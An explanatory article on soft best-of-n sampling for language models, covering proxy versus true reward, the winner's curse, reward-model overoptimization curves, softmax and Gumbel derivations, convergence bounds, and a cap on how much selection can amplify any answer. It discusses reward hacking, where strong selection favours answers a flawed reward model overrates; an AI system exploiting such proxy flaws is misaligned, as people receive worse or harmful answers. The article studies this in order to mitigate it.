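# Soft best-of-n sampling as a hedge against errors in a proxy reward

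## Background: best-of-n sampling and why the top score misleads

Soft best-of-n sampling chooses one answer from several that a language model has written to the same prompt. It is a variant of best-of-n sampling, an older and simpler method that returns the answer a scoring model rates highest. Because the scoring model makes mistakes, always taking the top score tends to select answers that the model has overrated. The soft variant is meant to address this problem.

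Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and each run draws one answer at random from that distribution. The model that supplies the draws is called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule for choosing actions, including a random one. The scores come from a reward model, usually a second language model with a final layer that outputs a single number. It is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the better answer, to give that answer the higher score.

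Best-of-n then takes three steps:

1. Draw n answers independently from the reference policy. Together they form the candidate pool.
2. Score every candidate with the reward model.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

Best-of-n sampling doesn't require retraining the language model, which is much of its appeal. In the terms of the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the reward model serves as a reranker rather than a training objective, so the method can be used with almost any model. However, it must generate n responses for every answer it returns.

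The weak point of best-of-n is the score it uses to pick an answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) distinguishes the proxy reward, which can be computed, from the true reward, which is the quality somebody wants, such as correctness or helpfulness, and usually can't be computed. The gap between the two is sizable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) reports that human annotators who compare answers agree with one another only about 60 to 75% of the time, and that the reward models trained for the paper matched held-out labels at about the same rate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, whatever the reference policy and whatever n, so the harm must come from errors in the ranking.

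### Score percentiles and the distance from the reference policy

Raw proxy scores have arbitrary units, and their spread differs from prompt to prompt, so it helps to replace each score with its percentile u, the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An answer with u = 0.9 scores at least as well as nine tenths of those answers. Leaving ties aside, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for an ordinary draw from the reference policy. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, build this uniformity into their definition of a reward, since best-of-n depends only on the ranking and any strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves the winner unchanged. In practice, one estimates u from a sample of scored answers.

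The behaviour of the winner now follows in two lines. The highest of n percentiles lies below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

n · u^(n−1)

The winner's percentile is uniformly distributed when n = 1 and concentrates near 1 as n grows. Its average is n/(n+1), which is also the chance that the winner outscores a fresh answer from the reference policy.

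How far has selection moved the output away from what the language model would normally write? The usual measure is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a sampler π and reference policy π_ref, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where the sum runs over all answers y. In words: take the answers the new sampler returns, ask how many times likelier each has become than before, and average the logarithm of that factor. It is zero when nothing has changed. A sampler that discards the lower-scoring half of the reference policy's answers doubles the probability of every answer in the upper half, so its divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Researchers like to keep the figure small because a sampler close to the reference policy should keep most of that model's abilities.

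For best-of-n, the likelihood factor at percentile u is just the density above. Averaging its logarithm over the winner's distribution gives log n + (n−1) × (average of log u), and the average of log u is −1/n. Hence the standard expression:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

| n | KL by the formula (nats) | Winner's average percentile | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 1% |
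| 4 | 0.64 | 0.800 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.941 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | over 99.9% |

The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching a large divergence takes a great many candidates. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500, which gives a divergence of about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many candidates for 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours on A100 GPUs.

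Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the true divergence can never exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and grows without limit. The derivation above fails here because the draws repeat the same answers. If no single answer has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is negligible for long free-form text and moderate n, but the formula can be badly off for one-word or multiple-choice answers.

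### The winner's curse

The last column of the table shows that at n = 1,000, almost every answer returned comes from the top 1% of the proxy's ranking, so the proxy's accuracy on the other 99% hardly matters. This is a problem because the scores at the top of a noisy ranking tend to be inaccurate.

Auction theorists know this as the winner's curse. When several bidders estimate the value of the same object, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) collects figures on this effect. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. The number of bidders also matters. Groups of three or four made part of the predicted profit, whereas groups of six or seven lost money. Candidates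 in a pool are like bidders in this respect, and the reward model's errors correspond to the bidders' misjudgements.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the effect. They study systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring version, but the arithmetic carries over. Suppose the true quality of candidates varies with standard deviation s, the score adds an independent error with standard deviation e, and both follow a normal distribution. Write σ for √(s² + e²), the spread of the scores, and κₙ for the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Then, on average,

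- the winner's score exceeds the pool's average by σκₙ;
- its true quality exceeds the average by only s²/(s² + e²) of that amount;
- the rest, e²/(s² + e²) × σκₙ, is overestimate.

The value of κₙ is about 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16. With s = e = 1, the best of 4 therefore scores 1.46 above average, but its true quality is only 0.73 above average. The best of 16 scores 2.50 above average, and its true quality is 1.25 above average. The overestimate thus grows from 0.73 to 1.25. It keeps growing slowly with n because κₙ approaches √(2 log n) from below, a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to best-of-n. The overestimate is smaller when the scores are less noisy. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the final score of a self-rewriting system overstated its accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when 16 test questions were used to decide what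 to keep, and by 1 to 5 points when 256 were used.

But the true quality rose as well, from 0.73 to 1.25. Independent, normally distributed noise makes the winner worse than its score suggests, but it does not make the best of 16 worse than the best of 4. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show formally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that under such noise the expected true reward always increases with the proxy reward. More selection lowers true quality only if the errors are worse among the highest scores than elsewhere. Gao and colleagues suggest that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and strong selection then picks answers far longer than any for which the rule held. The spread of the scores can also cause problems at the top. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains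 Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found that wrong answers to mathematics and programming problems score lower on average than right ones, but often with a larger variance, so the top score in a large enough pool can belong to a wrong answer.

### Overoptimization: the rise and fall of true reward

Overoptimization, or reward hacking, occurs when stronger selection still raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. It requires errors in the proxy, but Aminian and colleagues stress that selection must also be strong enough for the harm from those errors to outweigh the gain. Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the point where the true reward starts to fall.

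Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were the first to measure this systematically. The obstacle had been the enormous number of human judgements needed to trace the true reward along a whole curve. They replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the true reward by definition. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, which trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, and kept the rest for validation. They then ran best-of-n on a 1.2-billion-parameter reference policy with each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold rewards.

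The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward rose, levelled off and came down. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and zero for the reference policy's own average reward, the gold curve fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, beyond which the selected answers are worse than an unselected draw. The researchers chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results of their later tests at values up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

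Larger proxies had smaller β and higher peaks. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger reference policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold reward and gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Training the policy against the proxy by reinforcement learning also made the gold reward rise and then fall, but the curve was somewhat different and the KL divergence was much larger.

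These curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look quite different. Gao and colleagues show the winning answers to a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The pothole's score is a useful warning that the gold model is itself a reward model with its own errors. The experiment measures the gap between proxy and gold scores but doesn't measure the further gap between gold scores and what people want, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

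Coste and colleagues later reproduced this pattern with openly available models, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning version of the curve to training methods that use no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The height of the peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more data raises the peak, but very slowly. The fall after the peak is common but not universal. When Yano and colleagues tested highly ranked reward models on 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, accuracy kept improving in some settings, levelled off in others and declined in others.

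Drawing fewer candidates and stopping before the peak limits the damage, but n is a whole number, and when it is small, each increase of one changes the selection strength a lot. Another option is to keep the pool and change how step 3 picks from it. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), Mayrink Verdun and colleagues proposed picking at random from the same n candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. This is meant to make use of a score that is informative on the whole without trusting its extremes.

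## The soft selection rule, step by step

Soft best-of-n draws and scores the candidate pool exactly as best-of-n does and changes only step 3. Call the scores r₁, …, rₙ. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, which appeared in May 2025, the new step 3 is to return answer i with probability

pᵢ = exp(β·rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·rⱼ)

The inverse temperature β ≥ 0 sets how strongly the score affects the choice. The probability of selecting candidate i is proportional to exp(β·rᵢ). The rule requires almost no extra computation compared with best-of-n, since it uses the same answers and scores.

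Take a pool of four candidates with scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. At β = 3 their weights are 1.82, 4.48, 11.02 and 20.09, which add up to 37.41, so the top candidate wins with probability 20.09/37.41, or about 54%. The same calculation at other values of β gives:

| Candidate's score | β = 0 | β = 3 | β = 10 | β = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 4.9% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 12.0% | 0.6% | 0% |
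| 0.8 | 25% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 53.7% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Average score of the returned answer | 0.625 | 0.842 | 0.973 | 1.000 |

At β = 0, every weight equals 1, so the rule picks a candidate uniformly at random. Because all the candidates come from the reference policy, this is equivalent to drawing once from that policy, however large the pool. As β grows, the top candidate's weight increasingly exceeds the others and the rule approaches best-of-n, with candidates tied for the top equally likely to be chosen.

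The β needed to approximate best-of-n depends on the gap between the top scores. A candidate that scores 1.0 is exp(0.2β) times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.8, which is 1.8 times at β = 3 and 7.4 times at β = 10. In a pool of 100 candidates with scores spread evenly from 0.01 to 1, the top two scores are only 0.01 apart, so the top candidate is selected about 3% of the time at β = 3 and about 10% of the time at β = 10. A β that nearly reproduces best-of-n in a pool of four therefore favors the top candidate only slightly in this larger pool.

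The symbol λ means different things in different papers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* writes the weight as exp(score/λ), so its λ is a temperature, equal to 1/β. Khalaf and colleagues, some of whom also wrote that earlier paper, write exp(λ × score), so their λ is β itself. Setting λ = 0.1 gives the top candidate in the table an 88% chance under the first convention and a 26% chance under the second. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) and *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which applies the rule to robot control, both use β for the inverse temperature, as here. This β is unrelated to the β in the overoptimization curve of the previous section.

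### Where the rule comes from

The formula in step 3 is the softmax function, which is much older than language models. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, trace it to the work of Luce and list its names in other fields, including the Boltzmann distribution and the logit choice rule. Reinforcement learning has long used it to choose actions. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*, describe Boltzmann exploration, in which a learner starts with nearly random choices and gradually lowers the temperature to rely increasingly on what it has learned.

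Language-model researchers had also used close variants of the rule before May 2025. Aminian and colleagues credit an early practical version to Khanov and colleagues (2024), whose ARGS-stochastic method chooses randomly among the top candidates for the next token (a word or piece of a word). They add that the regularized best-of-n of Jinnai and colleagues (2024) can be written in the soft form. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues name the method of Puri and colleagues (2025) as the most similar to theirs. That method keeps n partial answers and, after each reasoning step, draws n replacements from them by softmax, whereas soft best-of-n draws a single answer. The May 2025 paper added a study of the rule for whole answers in its own right, with proofs about its output.

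### Expected score plus entropy

Why exponentials, and not probabilities proportional to the scores themselves? One answer is that the softmax solves a natural optimization problem, and this is how Aminian and colleagues introduce it. Suppose we may choose any probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for the candidates in a pool. If we maximize the expected score Σ pᵢrᵢ alone, all the probability goes to the top candidate, which is best-of-n. To spread the choice, add a bonus for entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log n, when all have equal shares. The objective is now

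F(p) = Σ pᵢrᵢ + H(p)/β

Differentiate with respect to pᵢ, with a multiplier μ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1:

rᵢ − (1 + log pᵢ)/β − μ = 0

Solving for log pᵢ gives β·rᵢ plus a constant shared by all candidates, so pᵢ is proportional to exp(β·rᵢ). *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) sets out this calculation for players who choose among moves.

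It remains to check that this is the only maximum. Gao and Pavel get this from the curvature of the entropy term, but the KL divergence gives a quicker route. Write q for the softmax probabilities and Z for the sum of the weights, so that log qᵢ = β·rᵢ − log Z. Solving this for rᵢ and substituting into F gives

F(p) = ( log Z − KL(p ‖ q) ) / β

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = q, so the softmax gives a higher F than any other choice of probabilities. In the pool above at β = 3, F is 1.207 for the softmax, 1.087 for a fair lottery and 1.000 for best-of-n.

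The derivation explains the rule's form but does not prove that the rule hedges well. The entropy bonus treats all candidates alike, regardless of which scores are wrong, so a candidate with a reliable score of 0.9 gets the same probability as one whose 0.9 is a wild guess. Whether spreading probability across candidates raises the true reward depends on how the proxy errs, which the optimization problem does not include.

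### The same rule as best-of-n with added noise

There is a second way to run step 3 that gives exactly the same probabilities. Add an independent random number to each β·rᵢ and return the candidate with the largest total. The random numbers must follow the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model extreme values. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) gives the recipe: draw U uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

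G = −log(−log U)

For the four candidates at β = 3, the values of β·rᵢ are 0.6, 1.5, 2.4 and 3.0. If the draws of U are 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.40, the noise terms are −0.19, 0.67, 1.50 and 0.09, and the totals are 0.41, 2.17, 3.90 and 3.09. The third candidate wins, although its score is the second highest. Over many repetitions it wins 29.5% of the time, as in the table.

The reason is that the selection is equivalent to a race. The quantity E = −log U behaves like a random waiting time for an event that happens once per unit of time on average, and G = −log E. Candidate i has weight wᵢ = exp(β·rᵢ), so its total equals −log(Eᵢ/wᵢ), and the largest total belongs to the candidate with the smallest Eᵢ/wᵢ. This ratio behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens wᵢ times per unit of time on average, so the selected candidate is the one whose event happens first. For candidate i, the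 probability of this is wᵢ/Σⱼwⱼ. Huijben and colleagues illustrate this with a poster session that eight students and two professors visit per hour on average, where the first visitor is a student with probability 8/(8 + 2).

The Gumbel form has the small practical advantage of working in one pass without the sum of the weights, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out. A program can therefore score answers as they arrive and keep only the current leader. The book also notes that normally distributed noise would not give a closed formula for the probabilities.

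Dividing βrᵢ + Gᵢ by β doesn't change how the candidates rank, so soft best-of-n is ordinary best-of-n applied to the noisier score rᵢ + Gᵢ/β. Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of π/√6, about 1.28, so the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.43 at β = 3 and 0.13 at β = 10. The top two candidates in the example differ by 0.2, so the noise often reverses their order at β = 3 but usually preserves it at β = 10.

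Adding noise to an already noisy score can help when the differences at the top of the ranking are misleading, because it makes the selection depend less on those differences. The noise doesn't correct any particular mistake, and if the highest-scoring candidates really are the best ones, it only makes the selection worse.

### The exact distribution of the returned answer

The probabilities so far are for one fixed pool. A user sees a single answer, so we also want the probability of a given answer y, averaged over all the pools the reference policy might produce. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues derive this exactly, using the symmetry among the candidates.

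The sampler returns y if some candidate equals y and the rule picks that candidate. Write Yᵢ for the i-th candidate and Z for the index that the rule picks. The rule picks only one index, so the n ways in which this can happen exclude one another and we may add their probabilities. All the candidates come from the same distribution and the rule takes no account of their order, so the n probabilities are equal, and it is enough to calculate the first and multiply by n:

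Pr(return y) = n · Pr(Y₁ = y) · Pr(Z = 1 given Y₁ = y)

The middle factor is π_ref(y), the probability of y under the reference policy. For the last factor, fix the first candidate at y, let the other n − 1 vary, and average the softmax probability over them:

π_soft(y) = n · π_ref(y) · E[ exp(β·r(y)) / ( exp(β·r(y)) + Σ exp(β·r(Yᵢ)) ) ]

Here the sum runs from i = 2 to n, and E denotes the average over those candidates. The result is exact for every n and β. It also holds when the pool contains duplicate answers, where the standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n fails.

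The fraction inside the average is never more than 1, so selection can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If we divide the top and bottom of the fraction by n, the factor that multiplies π_ref(y) becomes the answer's own weight divided by the average weight in its pool, averaged over pools. When pools are large, the average weight hardly varies from one to the next, so the output approaches the tilted distribution, which is the reference policy reweighted by exp(β × reward).

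A tiny case makes the formula concrete. Let the reference policy produce answer A, with score 1, and answer B, with score 0, equally often, and let n = 2. A quarter of pools contain only A, a quarter contain only B, and half contain both. In a mixed pool, A wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)). The overall probability of A is therefore

1/4 + 1/2 × 1/(1 + exp(−β))

This is 0.50 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 3 and 0.75 in the best-of-n limit. It never exceeds 0.75 at any β, because a quarter of the pools contain only B.

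Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real language model, because it runs over every possible pool. Khalaf and colleagues point out that soft best-of-n, unlike best-of-n, has no simple closed-form density even when the scores are percentiles, and they estimate its behaviour by simulating pools. But drawing a sample from the distribution takes only one pool and one random pick from that pool.

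### Why the scale of the scores matters

Adding the same constant c to every score multiplies every weight by exp(β·c), and this factor cancels when we divide by the sum. The probabilities therefore depend only on differences between scores. A reward model can add five points to every answer to one prompt and none to the answers to another without changing the selection probabilities for either prompt. Programmers use this property when they subtract the largest score before computing the exponentials to keep the numbers from growing too large for the computer.

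Multiplying all the scores by a factor does change the selection probabilities. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states for the softmax in general that this has the same effect as dividing the temperature by that factor, which is the same as multiplying β by it. Suppose a second reward model ranks the four candidates as before but gives them scores of 2, 5, 8 and 10. At β = 3, the top candidate is now selected 99.8% of the time instead of 54%, whereas best-of-n would return the same answer under both models. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only when the scale of the scores is known.

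Those units depend on how developers trained the reward model. Standard training on labeled pairs fits the difference between two scores to the log-odds that an annotator prefers the first answer. With raw scores and β = 1, soft best-of-2 therefore returns each answer with the reward model's estimated probability that an annotator would prefer it. But the spread of these scores depends on label quality. Khalaf and colleagues trained some reward models on data with 25% label noise. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, they favor even a clearly better answer only 75% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of log 3, or about 1.1. With clean labels the difference could be many times larger. The same β would then favor the higher-scoring answer only moderately with the first model but select it almost every time with the second.

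The spread of scores also varies between prompts. If the scores for one prompt span a tenth of a point and those for another span five points, a fixed β gives nearly random selection on the first and nearly hard selection on the second. This is reasonable if the wider span reflects real differences in quality, but harmful if it mostly reflects larger errors. Khalaf and colleagues used a single prompt in their synthetic experiment so that the scores would be comparable across all responses.

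Another weakness of raw scores is that softening them protects against small errors at the top but hardly at all against a very large one. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the top candidate in the first pool a score of 3.0 instead of 1.0. At β = 3, its weight rises from 20 to about 8,100, and its chance of being selected rises from 54% to 99.8%.

Percentiles remove both problems. Their scale is the same for every prompt and every reward model, so a given β always means the same thing, and no overrated answer can score above 1. In a pool of 100 at β = 3, no candidate can have more than a 17% chance of being selected, even if all the others score 0. Aminian and colleagues estimated the percentiles in their experiments by sampling 256 responses for every query, which adds considerable computation if the candidate pool is small.

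The other drawback is that percentiles discard the size of the gaps between raw scores. Raw scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 9.0 could have the same four percentiles as raw scores of 1, 4, 7 and 8. Discarding the gap is harmful if the 9.0 belongs to the only correct answer, but helpful if it belongs to an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model. Percentiles also squeeze the top 1% of answers into the interval from 0.99 to 1, where even β = 10 makes the best of them only about 1.1 times as likely to be selected as the worst. Soft selection on percentiles therefore favors good answers over poor ones but distinguishes little among the highest-scoring answers unless β is very large.

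## How score is traded against fidelity to the reference policy

Favoring high scores moves a sampler away from the reference policy. Ideally, it would gain as much expected score as possible for a given KL divergence from that policy. The tilted distribution does this, and soft best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution as the pool grows. How quickly it converges depends on β, the spread of the scores and sometimes the length of the answers.

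### The best score for a given divergence

The tilted distribution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by the exponential of its score:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(β·r(y)) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(β·r) over the reference policy's answers, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Aminian and colleagues derive this distribution by maximizing the expected score minus KL(π ‖ π_ref)/β. This is the softmax problem with all possible answers instead of the pool, and a penalty for diverging from the reference policy instead of the entropy bonus.

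To see that no other sampler does better, take logarithms in the definition, solve for β·r(y) and average over the answers of an arbitrary sampler π. The result is

β · E_π[r] = log Z + KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_β)

The divergence KL(π ‖ π_β) is zero when π is the tilted distribution π_β and positive otherwise. So among all samplers with the same divergence from the reference policy, the tilted distribution has the highest expected score, and any other sampler π falls short by KL(π ‖ π_β)/β. Increasing β from zero traces out the highest expected score available at each divergence from the reference policy.

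Best-of-n generally lies below this frontier. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues illustrate the shortfall at small n with three possible answers, which the reference policy gives with probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05. To put numbers on it, suppose that these answers score 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively:

| n | KL from the reference policy (nats) | Average score of best-of-n | Highest average score at that KL |
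|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.268 | 0.276 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 0.618 | 0.654 |
| 64 | 2.78 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

Best-of-8 returns the middle answer 56% of the time and the top answer 34%, while the tilted distribution with the same divergence returns them 32% and 50% of the time. Hard selection ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so much of its divergence comes from making the middle answer more likely, even though that answer is only half as good as the top one. At n = 64 nearly every pool contains the top answer, and the difference between the two methods disappears.

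A sampler on the frontier between score and fidelity departs from the reference policy as little as possible for the proxy reward it gains. That gain is useful only if the proxy reward is accurate.

### How fast soft best-of-n gets there

Nobody can draw from the tilted distribution of a language model directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Soft best-of-n gets around this with importance sampling, an old technique for studying one distribution with draws from another. Each draw receives a weight equal to the ratio of its two probabilities, which here is exp(β·r)/Z. The unknown Z is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when we divide each weight by the sum of the weights, and what remains is the softmax of step 3. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, analyse soft best-of-n in these terms. (Best-of-Poisson,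 which draws a random number of candidates, approximates the same target by another route.)

The main theorem of Mayrink Verdun and colleagues bounds the distance that remains at a given n:

KL(π_β ‖ π_soft) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n)

CV is the coefficient of variation of exp(β·r) over the reference policy's answers, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The proof uses w(y) = π_β(y)/π_ref(y), the factor by which the target changes an answer's probability.

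1. By the exact formula for the sampler's output, π_soft(y) equals π_β(y) times the average of 1/x, where x is the mean of the n candidates' factors when one of the candidates is y.
2. The average of 1/x is never less than 1 divided by the average of x. The other n − 1 factors average 1, so π_soft(y) is at least π_β(y) / (1 + (w(y) − 1)/n).
3. The divergence is therefore at most the average of log(1 + (w − 1)/n) over answers from the target. Taking the average inside the logarithm can only increase the result, and the average of w under the target is 1 + CV².

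If all scores lie between 0 and 1, CV² is at most sinh²(β/2), which gives the simpler bound sinh²(β/2)/n. At β = 3 the bound is about 4.5/n, so 46 candidates guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1. At β = 10 it is about 5,500/n, and the same guarantee requires about 55,000 candidates. The theorem therefore guarantees a divergence of at most ε whenever β ≤ log(1 + 4nε). With 64 candidates and ε = 0.1, β can be as high as about 3.3.

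These figures describe an unusual worst case. At β = 10, it is a prompt where one answer in 22,000 scores 1 and the rest score 0. The target returns the rare answer half the time, but a pool of 64 almost never contains it. Percentile scores rule this case out because they are uniform by construction. Their CV² is (β/2)·coth(β/2) − 1, which is 0.66 at β = 3 and 4.0 at β = 10, so about 7 and 40 candidates, respectively, are enough for the same guarantee. This is another argument for using percentiles if the sampler is meant to behave like its target.

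The expected score also converges to the target's as the number of candidates n grows. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues show that, for scores between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most a fraction M/(M + n) of the target's expected score, where M + 1 is the largest factor by which the target could raise an answer's probability. With percentile scores and 64 candidates, the shortfall is at most about 3% at β = 3 and 12% at β = 10.

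### Is the 1/n rate tight?

Mayrink Verdun and colleagues also state that the rate can't be improved. Their second theorem gives a lower bound of order 1/√n on the total variation distance between the target and the sampler's distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same set of answers. The bound would imply a divergence of at least order 1/n, and they add a two-answer example that is supposed to attain it.

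This part appears to be wrong, and a small case is enough to check it. Let the reference policy give two answers equally often, and let their weights exp(β·r) be 3 and 1. The target returns the better answer with probability 3/4. The sampler's probability follows from counting how many of the n candidates are the better answer:

| n | Sampler's probability of the better answer | Gap to the target | KL(π_β ‖ π_soft) | Upper bound |
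|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.131 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.035 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.056 | 0.0077 | 0.061 |
| 8 | 0.724 | 0.026 | 0.0017 | 0.031 |

With only two answers, the gap is the total variation distance. It shrinks roughly as 1/n, so doubling the number of candidates roughly halves it, whereas a rate of 1/√n would require four times as many. The divergence shrinks roughly as 1/n². At n = 8, the upper bound is 18 times the true value.

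Both proofs contain errors. The argument for the lower bound implies that, for large n, every answer is less likely under the sampler than under the target, which is impossible because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The calculation for the two-answer example drops a term of order 1/n as if it were of order 1/n². With the numbers above and n = 8, its approximations for the two answers are 0.706 and 0.267, which sum to 0.973 instead of 1.

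The literature on importance sampling supports the same conclusion. *BR-SNIS* (2022), a paper on reducing the bias of this kind of sampling, proves that the sampler's average differs from the target's by at most a constant divided by n − 1. Applied to the probability of any set of answers, this bound contradicts a floor of order 1/√n once n is large. Phan and colleagues (October 2026) cite the rate as O(1/n) and mention no correction, which does no harm because the rate is correct as an upper bound.

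The mistake works in users' favor. Once the pool is large enough for its average weight to be stable, doubling the pool cuts the divergence from the target to about a quarter of its previous value, compared with the half guaranteed by the theorem.

### A cap on how much likelier any answer becomes

The target may favor bad answers that the reward model overrates, so closeness to it is not obviously a safety property. A cautious user would benefit more from a limit on how much selection can raise the probability of any particular answer. Selection raises it by a factor of at most n, and softening lowers this limit.

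The factor for answer y is n times the average of its softmax probability over pools that contain it. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the answer's own weight is at most exp(β), and each of the other n − 1 weights is at least 1. The softmax probability is therefore at most exp(β)/(exp(β) + n − 1). Multiplying by n and dividing top and bottom by exp(β) gives the cap:

π_soft(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−β))

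| n | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 | β = ∞ (best-of-n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 64 | 2.6 | 15.5 | 63.8 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 19.7 | 957 | 1,000 |

The cap grows without limit as the pool grows under best-of-n, but under soft selection it levels off at exp(β), which is 20.1 at β = 3. If raw scores span a range R instead of 1, this limit becomes exp(βR). If they have no known range, the only cap is the factor n.

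The cap on how much more likely an answer can become also limits expected harm. Let h(y) be any nonnegative measure of harm, such as 1 for an answer with dangerous instructions and 0 for all others. At n = 64 and β = 3, no answer becomes more than 15.5 times as likely, so expected harm is at most 15.5 times its value under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 answers, soft best-of-64 gives them at most about 15 times in 10,000, while best-of-64 could give them almost 64 times.

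This guarantee holds even if the reward model gives its highest scores to exactly the dangerous answers, because the derivation does not depend on any connection between score and quality. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of the reference policy's answers, offer the same kind of guarantee.

This protection has a drawback, because the cap applies equally to excellent answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The cap alone is also not a reason to prefer soft selection. Best-of-15 has a cap of 15, slightly lower than that of soft best-of-64 at β = 3, and needs less than a quarter of the candidates. Any advantage of soft selection over drawing fewer answers must come from how the two methods use the scores below the cap.

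### How far the sampler itself moves

The cap also limits the sampler's divergence from the reference policy. KL(π_soft ‖ π_ref) is the average logarithm of the likelihood factor, so it can't exceed the logarithm of the cap, which is 2.74 nats at n = 64 and β = 3. Aminian and colleagues prove this bound for selection by the true reward, but the same argument works for any score between 0 and 1. As β goes to infinity, the bound approaches log n, which they note is looser than the standard expression for best-of-n.

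For typical scores the bound is very loose. Phan and colleagues prove that the sampler never strays further from the reference policy than its target does:

KL(π_soft ‖ π_ref) ≤ KL(π_β ‖ π_ref)

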